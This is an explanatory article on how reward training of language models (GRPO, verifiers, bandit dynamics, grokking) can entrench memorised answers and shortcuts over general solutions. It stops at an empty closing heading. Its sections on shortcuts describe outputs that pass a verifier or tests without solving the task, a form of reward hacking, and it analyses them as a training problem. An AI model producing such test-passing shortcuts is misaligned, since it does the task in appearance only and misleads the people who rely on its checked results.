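# Early shortcuts and lost exploration in reinforcement learning for language models

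## How a language model is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. The method mostly strengthens behaviour that the model already produces, so the result may depend on what the model produces early. If a memorised answer or a crude trick scores first, reward may entrench it before the model tries a better method. Researchers have studied the parts of this process separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

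A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This makes the model a *policy*, a probability distribution over the outputs it may give to a prompt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far and the action as the next token, with the score arriving only after the last token in the simplest arrangement. One complete output sampled during training is a *rollout*.

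The score can come from a second neural network that imitates human judgements, or from an ordinary program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly published training recipe, named training with a program reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program, or *verifier*, checks whether the final answer matches a known one or whether the output meets a stated constraint. It gives a fixed reward if the output passes and none if it fails.

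### One training step

For example, the trainer might sample eight rollouts from the current policy for the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" Two end in 408, the correct answer. One of these splits the product into 340 plus 68 and adds, while the other gives 408 with no working. The remaining six end in various wrong numbers. The verifier gives the two correct rollouts a 1 and the rest a 0.

The next job is to turn these marks into *advantages*, which measure how much better each rollout scored than the average for its prompt. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a rollout should be expected to score. GRPO does without the extra network and uses the average of the group. (In *DeepSeekMath* a learned reward model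 supplied the scores; RLVR puts a verifier in its place.) For a rollout i with reward Rᵢ, in a group whose rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

In the example, μ is 2/8 = 0.25, and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group.

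Finally, the optimiser changes the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, adjusting the weights in proportion to the size of the advantage. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a wasted or mistaken step in a correct rollout is reinforced as strongly as the steps that led to the correct answer. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. The trainer then samples from the updated policy on new prompts.

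The rollout with working and the rollout without it both received +1.73. Nothing in the update separates them.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, and ignoring clipping and other regularising terms, the update equals σ times the difference between two averages: the average direction that favours the correct rollouts minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. So σ affects how strongly the prompt changes the weights. For a group of eight, the numbers are as follows.

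| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Multiplier on the update (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success gets a hard push when it turns up. But a group in which every rollout fails, or every rollout succeeds, contributes nothing. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (The formula then reads 0/0; implementations add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group.)

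Bay and Yearick call a group silent when its answers all succeed or all fail, which leaves no signal to train on. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of size G is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, that is about 66% at a group size of eight. They also applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using a log of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. On average, 44% of the prompts would yield no signal at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64. These figures are calculated from one model's log, and in a live run the share would change as the model improved. Still, silent groups are clearly common in this kind of training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples other prompts until the batch is full.

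A prompt gives no training signal when its eight rollouts all fail or all succeed. When all eight fail, the update does not reinforce the wrong answers. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the prompt simply provides no correction, while updates from other prompts keep changing the same weights. When all eight succeed, training on that prompt stops, whatever method the rollouts used. If all eight recite a memorized 408, for example, the reward does not push the model towards working the sum out.

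### Exploration when sampling is all there is

In most of reinforcement learning, exploitation means choosing the action that has scored best so far, and exploration means trying other actions to learn their value. Classical algorithms keep records to guide exploration, and some add a bonus to actions the learner has rarely tried. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, observe that RLVR has no equivalent and does not track how uncertain an action's value is. Its only randomness comes from sampling multiple responses to the same prompt.

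For a language model in RLVR, exploration means sampling outputs other than the usual one, and exploitation means shifting probability towards outputs that have already earned reward. The policy has to produce a method on some prompt before training can reinforce it. Because prompts share weights, a method rewarded on one sum may then become more likely on another where it was never sampled. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the constraint when it says that the policy can improve only on trajectories it has already sampled.

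If a correct approach has probability 0.01, a group of eight rollouts misses it 92.3% of the time, by Zhou's calculation, and a group of 64 would still miss it about 53% of the time. Larger groups help much less when the probability is one in a million, because the extra rollouts are drawn from the same distribution, as *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) notes.

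*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the available choices, where p is the probability of each choice. With two choices at 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90% and 10% it is 0.47, at 99% and 1% it is 0.08, and when the policy always makes the same choice it is zero. For a language model, researchers usually average entropy over token positions, so the result reflects variety in wording as well as variety in method. A model that always uses the same method can still have fairly high entropy if it varies the wording.

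Many training recipes add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning began). The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It protects options that the base model had, but it also holds the policy back from moving far towards anything new. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty, with the stated aim of helping exploration.

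Entropy describes the spread of outputs without regard to whether any of them are right. For that, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one success: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the approach with probability 0.01, pass@1 is 1%, pass@8 about 8% and pass@256 about 92%.

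Training can raise pass@k for small k while lowering it for large k. For example, a base model that solves each of two test problems with probability 0.1 has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. If training makes the model certain to solve one problem and unable to solve the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%. This helps a user who takes the first answer but hurts one who can sample 64 answers and has a checker.

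### Stored answers and computed ones

A network can produce 408, the correct answer to "17 × 24", in more than one way. A *circuit* is a set of weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes between prompt and output) that together carry out one identifiable computation. One circuit might link the string "17 × 24" to "408" because that calculation appeared often in the training text. Another might multiply the parts and carry. *Memorisation* is producing a stored answer to a particular input instead of computing it. A *general solution* is a computation that solves the task on new cases as well as on the training cases.

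A model's written working is poor evidence of whether it calculated an answer or retrieved it. The model may do a small sum internally and write only the result, or it may recite a worked solution it has seen before. Changing the input is a better test. A model that has only stored the answer to 17 × 24 can't retrieve the answer to 17 × 26, while one that multiplies gets 442. A model could also combine the two methods by recalling 17 × 20 and computing the rest.

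Memorised answers are one kind of *shortcut*, a way of earning reward that doesn't carry out the intended task and fails when conditions change. In programming, a shortcut might be code that returns the expected outputs for the tests in use but fails on other inputs. Some shortcuts rely on mistakes by the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. Even a verifier that judges every answer correctly leaves room for shortcuts if it checks only the answer. Pan and colleagues list heuristic shortcuts and the memorisation of whole solution paths among the things a good reward must discourage.

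### The hypothesis

From these pieces one can assemble an account of how reward training might go wrong. It is a hypothesis, and it makes four separate claims:

1. Shallow solutions are available first. At the start of training, the policy produces memorised answers and shortcuts more readily than general solutions.
2. Reward strengthens them. Equally rewarded rollouts get equal advantages, so, as Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, note, whichever kind turns up more often collects more of the total credit.
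3. Variety falls. As probability gathers on what has scored, rollouts come to resemble one another.
4. Better solutions go unsampled. The policy no longer produces them often enough for reward to find them.

If all four claims hold, the result is *early lock-in*, in which a behaviour becomes dominant because it was likely or sampled early, while an equal or better one goes untried. But each claim can hold or fail independently. For example, a base model may well produce the general method more often than any shortcut. Reward would then strengthen the general method, and variety would fall with little of value lost.

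An action that is strengthened early may not stay ahead, either. Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a policy with three possible actions. When two actions earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more likely pulls further ahead. But when one action earns more than the others, the policy eventually converges to it under exact gradient updates, even if a lower-reward action was more likely for a while. Geodesic cautions that these toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

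Falling variety does not always hurt performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that deliberately minimising entropy can raise accuracy in RLVR. Overman and Bayati offer a possible reason from a simplified model, in which a learner repeatedly picks among options of unknown value and grows steadily greedier. When many options are close to the best, the greedy learner does nearly as well as possible, because whatever it settles on is probably good. But it can commit to a bad option because of early luck if there are only a few to choose from. They present the likeness to RLVR as an analogy, but it raises the question of how many good solutions the base model could easily reach.

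Better solutions can also go unsampled for reasons other than reward. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) sorted rollouts from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters into broad solution strategies before doing any reinforcement learning of their own. The samples for a given problem mostly followed a single strategy. On problems where the first group of rollouts all failed, extra sampling from the best alternative strategy solved more than the same amount of extra ordinary sampling. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, since nobody knows in advance which alternative will be best. Still, because the samples were already narrow before the researchers' training, blaming reward for a missing solution requires showing that the same model could find it beforehand.

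## Why shallow solutions are learned first

The hypothesis's first claim concerns the model before reward training begins. If that model readily produces memorised answers and shortcuts, it mostly learned them in pretraining, which involves no rewards or rollouts. Pretraining gives the network an input and the right output, and *gradient descent* adjusts every weight to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the network assigns the right output a low probability. The loss depends only on the output, so a lookup table and a real method can both bring it close to zero. It therefore matters which of them gradient descent reaches first.

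### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by a mathematical rule. Some networks fitted all their training examples while still performing at chance level on examples they hadn't seen. With much more training, they reached perfect accuracy on those too. The researchers called this late improvement *grokking* and found that it took more training on smaller datasets.

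Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer (a very small version of the kind of network behind language models) on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The training set held about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or 30%, and the network went through it 40,000 times. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes, then climbed to nearly 100%.

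By then the network was adding by rotation. It turned each number a into an angle, 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and represented the sine and cosine of that angle. Standard trigonometric identities then gave the sine and cosine for a + b. To score a candidate answer c, the network computed

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single k leaves near-ties. With k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, almost exactly one full turn. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the candidate that is off by 8 gets about 1.4. Deleting these five frequencies from the network cut its accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved performance. That is strong evidence that the network really did work this way.

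Nanda and colleagues knew the computation, so they could track it during training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation circuit while its accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Finally, *weight decay* removed the memorised answers. Weight decay is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. Test accuracy jumped during this last stage. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers had obscured the general circuit until then. A network can therefore contain a general solution for some time before its test accuracy improves. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok.

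### Why the general circuit wins in the end

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out to explain why a network with a nearly perfect training score would change its method. The network minimises a sum of two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when the network gets every training answer right, it can lower the prediction loss further by becoming more confident. This requires larger *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and larger logits normally require larger weights, which the second term penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits fit the training data, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient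 one and weakening the other.

On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. To test this, the researchers replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. The simulation reproduced the delayed improvement in test performance. When they made the general table less efficient, test performance never recovered. When both tables could be learned at the same speed, test performance improved at once, with no memorising phase. The theory therefore explains why the general circuit eventually replaces the memorising one, but assumes that the memorising one is learned first.

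The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient. A general circuit can handle more examples without larger weights, whereas a memorising circuit needs larger weights for nearly every example added. The general circuit is therefore more efficient only above some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues predicted two new behaviours from this and then observed both. A network that had already grokked fell back to poor test accuracy when they continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size. Near the critical size, a network's test accuracy improved late and only partly, reaching 83% in one run. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, as long as there is some weight decay.

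The return to memorising matters most here because it means that a model can lose a general solution it has already learned. According to the theory, removing examples is enough to cause this.

Dmitry, writing on the forum LessWrong, gives a rougher version of the same accounting. He divides the share of cases that a circuit handles by the circuit's complexity. Memorising a single example out of D is always possible and scores about 1/D, so a rule that scores lower isn't worth learning. The rule for regular French verbs scores well above 1/D, while an irregular verb may have to be memorised. But he also notes that parity problems (deciding whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones) have an efficient general solution that gradient descent can't find in reasonable time. Weight decay can favour a general circuit only after training has begun to build it.

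### What later work confirmed and changed

Later studies have largely confirmed the rotation method. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that networks that read their input step by step also rely on a few frequencies. But the details vary more than the early work suggested. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that some simple networks use every distinct frequency available, that one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains which frequencies emerge by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, which usually means that small advantages in the random starting weights determine which components training strengthens. If so, chance helps determine which of several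 equally general solutions a network learns, before any reward is involved.

The cause of the delay is less settled. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute it to the overall size of the weights. Training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only in a middle range of sizes, so a network with oversized weights can fit its training data long before it generalises. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it was first seen. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which has no competing circuits. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose search is guided by both error and complexity. Competing circuits may still explain the delay in modular addition, but a long memorising phase is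 not a fixed property of a task, since researchers can lengthen or remove it by changing the set-up.

### When an easy feature uses up the error

Grokking ends well because the general circuit keeps receiving some signal. *Gradient starvation* is the case where it receives almost none. Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, and let m be its margin on one example, the score for the right class minus the score for the wrong one. The usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the push that this example gives to any feature that could raise m is proportional to

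1 / (1 + eᵐ)

The magnitude of the logistic loss gradient with respect to the margin m is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5, about 75 times smaller. Once an easy feature has brought an example to a margin of 5, that example contributes little to learning any other feature.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points on a plane and a two-layer network of 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could separate the classes, and the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. It still did not learn the curved boundary with longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser or a different architecture. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation"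 and proved a related effect in a simplified model, where a feature that appears in every example of a class slows the learning of one that appears in only some of them.

Weight decay gets a model past the shallow solution in modular addition but not here, probably because a lookup table for 3,830 sums takes a lot of weight and a straight line takes very little. Weight decay removes a shallow solution only if it needs more weight than the alternative, and many shortcuts need little. For instance, guessing the most common answer takes less weight than working the answer out.

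### Merging circuits, or taking the easiest next step

Two hypotheses from online forums concern the order in which circuits form. In *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) argued, without testing the idea, that gradient descent merges shallow circuits into general ones. By "general" Pope means only that a circuit covers more of the training data. A circuit that handles one training example is reinforced only when that example comes up, and updates from other examples tend to erode it. A circuit that handles two is reinforced twice as often. Shallow circuits are therefore easier to form, but broader ones last better and gradually absorb them. In Pope's own example, the merged circuit still memorises both answers and would fail on anything new, so learning a real rule would require further merging.

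Rohin Shah, who later co-led the circuit-efficiency paper, objected in the comments. He thought gradual merging probably does describe most neural networks but would produce smooth improvement, so grokking would be an exception that occurs when nothing useful lies between memorising and the true rule. He attributed the slow pace of grokking to the tiny updates that remain once the training answers are nearly right, and predicted that larger steps would speed it up. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and steps ten times larger cut the grokking stage from about 1,700 updates to 150. In Pope's runs, a tenfold increase prevented the network from generalising at all, but a fiftyfold increase helped. Lieberum found that no increase helped on a harder task, combining permutations. Shah gave up the prediction. These quick, informal experiments don't favour either explanation by much.

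The other hypothesis is that gradient descent learns whatever is easiest next. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* compares a solution that needs 20 parameters set correctly at once with one made of two halves of ten parameters, each useful on its own. If each parameter had two possible settings, blind guessing would face about a million combinations in the first case and about two thousand in the second. Gradient descent is not blind guessing, but it needs each step to reduce the loss, so training should tend to produce collections of small, separately useful circuits, even where a single method would be simpler overall.

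The post tests a consequence of this with images that combine a handwritten digit and a background pattern. Either one is enough to determine the label. The network memorised the patterns and learned to read the digits at similar rates, and the digit-reading part seemed, if anything, more stable.

The network learned two features that each reveal the answer, which seems to contradict gradient starvation. A calculation in the post suggests how both can be true. Suppose each feature settles 90% of cases and leaves the network with a one-in-ten chance of guessing the rest correctly. If the two features' hard cases are independent, using both leaves only 1% of cases unsettled, and the loss is about ten times lower. The cases that one feature leaves unsettled therefore still provide a training signal for the other. So a shallow solution should block a better one only if it fits nearly everything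 in the training data. The post also reports a problem for its own hypothesis. In a modular addition network, circuits often formed in pairs or triples, which would be unlikely if training picked up easy circuits one at a time.

### Memorising with a general circuit

In some tasks the order is reversed, and the network learns the general rule before it memorises exceptions. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the true sum in every digit, so the network could reproduce it only by memorising it. By step 4,000 the network was giving the correct answers to almost all of these corrupted sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to memorise the wrong ones only after step 5,000.

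Memorisation also made use of the network's arithmetic. When Du and colleagues read out the network's intermediate results on corrupted sums, the correct leading digit appeared about half the time in the second-to-last layer, compared with about 10% for the memorised digit. In the final layer, the memorised digit replaced the correct one. Individual neurons changed little overall. One neuron's activation on the sum 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, but its pattern on other sums stayed largely the same.

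A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and the network again had to memorise some wrong answers. The circuit for answering new questions correctly used 19% of the network's internal connections. Nearly all of these were also part of the circuit for the memorised answers, which was about twice as large. When the researchers erased the network's internal record of who Adam's mentor was, its recall of the memorised answers became substantially worse, even though a stored answer shouldn't need that intermediate step.

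This fits Varma and colleagues' account, in which memorising comes first only if the general circuit is slower to learn. In addition with ordinary digits, partial rules improve predictions immediately on the 95% of answers that are correct. Du and colleagues don't claim that the order they found is universal, and they cite grokking as a counterexample. Their result also applies only loosely to shortcuts. Memorising was the only way to fit the wrong answers, since no rule could have produced them, whereas a shortcut in RLVR earns the same reward as the real method and could replace it. The leading digit, which they measured, is also easy to predict. They report that a linear model that memorises pairs of leading digits already predicts it well.

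### Large language models

All of these networks are tiny, and most were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Large language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once, but they also start with shallow patterns. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* followed five pretraining runs and found that the models produced short repetitive phrases before they could write longer, coherent text. But reinforcement learning starts after pretraining on trillions of tokens, and by then the order in which the model first learned these patterns may no longer matter.

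Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined that later period in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They tested *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during pretraining, from two families of openly published models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule of thumb recommends for their size. In each of six groups of tests, following a tempting pattern gives a different answer from doing the real task. In one, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose correct answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 62. A model that continues the run answers 33, and one that subtracts answers 6.

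OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings appeared throughout the tests, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The underlying probabilities swung as well as the scores, a single further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. OLMo3-32B followed the real task more often than OLMo3-7B, which stayed near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining.

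Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned early, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining may determine which prevail. The first version of their study, posted in May 2026, stated more confidently that the two behaviours come from distinct circuits and that the data "decides" between them. Neither version locates any circuits. The role of the data has some direct support, since further pretraining on text chosen to encourage one behaviour made the model show it more consistently, though the researchers call this experiment preliminary and ran it on only one test. Competition for capacity remains a guess. The model also doesn't switch between behaviours on all tasks at once. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on sentiment and topic tests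 were almost unrelated.

The choice of checkpoint affected later training. Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well on their tests, and one from 4.9 trillion, which did badly, and trained both on worked mathematics solutions, without reward. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. In the May version, they mention that they had first tried reinforcement learning but abandoned it because the model's written reasoning quickly became shorter. They suspected a bias towards short answers on easy questions. Early lock-in might look like this, but they did not investigate it.

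Models therefore tend to learn shallow solutions first in early pretraining and on some small tasks, but not on others. The evidence suggests that a model about to enter reinforcement learning may follow a shallow pattern on one prompt and do the real task on another, and that the balance can change within 20 billion tokens. The hypothesis requires that shortcuts outnumber general solutions among the first rollouts on the training prompts, but none of these studies counted them.

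## How reward strengthens what is sampled first

The hypothesis's second claim is that reward strengthens whatever the model already produces, and has a larger effect on what it produces more often. A simple mathematical model called a *bandit*, after the slot machine, makes this claim precise. It treats each way of answering a prompt as an option with a fixed reward, and the policy repeatedly picks an option and collects the reward. A bandit leaves out most of a language model's complexity, including the weights that different answers share, so its predictions need checking against real training runs.

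### Probability times advantage

Each option i has a logit θᵢ that training adjusts, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

If option i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is J = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ. The *policy gradient* changes each logit in proportion to how much J would rise if that logit rose slightly. Raising θᵢ by a tiny amount ε raises πᵢ by επᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ by επᵢπⱼ. Per unit of ε, J therefore changes by

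πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)rᵢ − πᵢ Σ πⱼrⱼ (summing over every j except i) = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The second factor, rᵢ − J, is the option's advantage. Each logit moves by the option's probability times its advantage, so the logit of a high-reward option barely moves if the policy almost never picks that option.

Now suppose that options i and j both earn the highest reward, r, and that i starts out likelier. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, appear to have been the first to prove that i's lead keeps growing. The post by Geodesic gives a shorter proof. The two probabilities share a denominator, so ln(πᵢ/πⱼ) = θᵢ − θⱼ, and under the gradient this gap changes at the rate

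πᵢ(r − J) − πⱼ(r − J) = (πᵢ − πⱼ)(r − J)

The factor r − J is positive as long as some worse option has any probability, because that option keeps the average reward below the maximum. The factor πᵢ − πⱼ is positive at the start, so the gap widens, which keeps πᵢ − πⱼ positive. The gap therefore never shrinks, and j never catches up.

The effect can be large. Say two equally good options start at 20% and 10%, and failure, which earns nothing, has the other 70%. By the time failure has fallen to about 1%, the two good options have about 92% and 7%, so a lead of two to one has become more than thirteen to one. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader's probability eventually approaches 100%, but in this model it should. The logit updates always sum to zero, so as the logits of worse options fall without limit, some other logit has to rise without limit. Their proof also shows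 that exp(−θⱼ) − exp(−θᵢ) stays constant between equally good options, so only the leader's logit can rise without limit.

This tie-breaking depends on the factor πᵢ, and some algorithms remove that factor. The *natural gradient* rescales each update to account for how strongly a change in the logits affects the probabilities. With exact natural gradients, each logit moves by its option's reward. The logits of two equally rewarded options then move together, and Barzdukas and colleagues note that the ratio between the options' probabilities never changes. The tendency of reward to favour the likelier of two equally rewarded options therefore depends on the kind of update, and a different optimiser could weaken it.

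### A shortcut against a general solution

Reinforcement is more worrying when the more likely option is also worse. Suppose a model attempting a programming problem produces a shortcut that earns a reward of 0.5 in 20% of its attempts, and a general solution that earns 1 in 1% of them. If all other attempts earn nothing, the average reward is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.11.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | First change to logit |
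|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.20 | 0.5 | +0.39 | +0.078 |
| General solution | 0.01 | 1 | +0.89 | +0.0089 |
| Failure | 0.79 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.0869 |

The general solution has more than twice the shortcut's advantage, yet the shortcut's logit grows about nine times faster.

If we continue to follow the exact gradient with a step size of 1, the shortcut's probability passes 90% after just over 20 updates. The general solution's probability rises to about 1.4%, then falls to about 0.5% as the shortcut's grows. The general solution's logit never stops rising, but for a long time it rises too slowly to matter. As the average reward approaches 0.5, the shortcut has almost no advantage left, and the general solution becomes more likely. It overtakes the shortcut at around 440 updates and has passed 90% by about 455. A developer who stopped at update 300 would have a policy that used the shortcut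 nearly every time, and a reward curve that had been flat for most of the run.

Real training also works from samples. A group of eight rollouts, as before, misses a 1% option about 92% of the time, but it contains the shortcut at least once about 83% of the time. When the general solution is missing and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward, the general solution's logit doesn't move in this model. When the general solution is present, it gets a strong push. In a group with one general solution, two shortcuts and five failures, for instance, it gets a bigger push than the two shortcuts combined. But these pushes come in only about one group in thirteen, and the shortcut needs only about 20 updates to take over. Even if the general solution stayed at 1% throughout, about one run in five would never sample it in 21 groups of eight.

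### Why the best option should still win eventually

The shortcut does lose in the end, and this is a general result. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, review proofs that a softmax policy following exact gradients converges to the best option from any starting point, provided that one option is strictly best. With a suitable step size, the shortfall in average reward after t updates is at most

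5 / (c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any time during training. The guarantee is therefore weak when the best option nearly disappears. At half a percent, c² is 0.000025, and the formula promises a shortfall below 0.1 only after two million updates. (This is a worst-case bound, and the shortcut example gets there in under 500.)

In this model, a high starting probability isn't enough to make a worse option win permanently. The shortcut lasts only if training stops early, the samples are unrepresentative, or both options earn the same reward. The last possibility matters a great deal for RLVR, where a shortcut that passes every check earns the same reward as the general solution on the training prompts.

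### How sampling can commit a policy to a worse option

With some algorithms, unlucky samples can make a policy settle permanently on a worse option. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond variance reduction* with two options, worth 1 and 0. They used a sampled version of the natural gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the option just picked. They subtracted a *baseline* from the reward, as GRPO does with its group average, but fixed theirs at −1. The worthless option then scored 0 − (−1) = +1, so picking it made the policy more likely to pick it again. In 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worthless option. The researchers call such updates *committal* and describe a vicious cycle in which bad updates lead to worse samples, which lead to more bad updates.

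A baseline of −1 is an odd choice, and any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented the problem. But the researchers also constructed a three-option problem where the baseline statisticians would normally recommend, the one that makes the updates least noisy, fails. It can fall below the reward of the second-best option, so that picking that option reinforces it, and some runs never recover. In their plotted runs, using the policy's current average reward as the baseline led to the best option every time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that this choice ensures convergence for the sampled natural gradient.

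Mei and colleagues explain why only some kinds of update can trap a policy. They consider a run in which training happens to pick the same option at every update, and ask how quickly the chance of picking anything else shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t, the chances add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so another option is certain to turn up eventually. If it shrinks like 1/t², they add up to only about 1.64, and there is a real chance that nothing else ever turns up. Plain policy gradients shrink it slowly enough that another option is certain to be sampled, but the natural gradient and the *normalised* gradient, which gives every update the same length, do not. Both converge much faster than the plain gradient when gradients are exact, but with sampling each has some chance of settling permanently on any option, however poor. Mei and colleagues prove that no algorithm without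 outside information about which option is best can both converge faster than 1/t and be certain of finding the best option. Their proofs assume rewards without noise.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) later proved that the plain method reaches the best option with noisy rewards and a small constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant step size, as long as no two options have the same average reward. As the policy comes close to always choosing one option, the updates to that option shrink, so the policy can still sample others. Both results describe what happens given unlimited time. The 2024 paper calls this "weak" exploration and leaves good finite-time performance as an open problem.

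It isn't obvious which result applies to language models. Researchers often interpret PPO, the algorithm that GRPO modifies, as a form of natural gradient, which would put it among the risky methods. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is close to the baseline that avoids the trap. Developers also care less about whether a policy would escape after infinitely many updates than about what it does after a few hundred.

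### When the highest-scoring option is the wrong one

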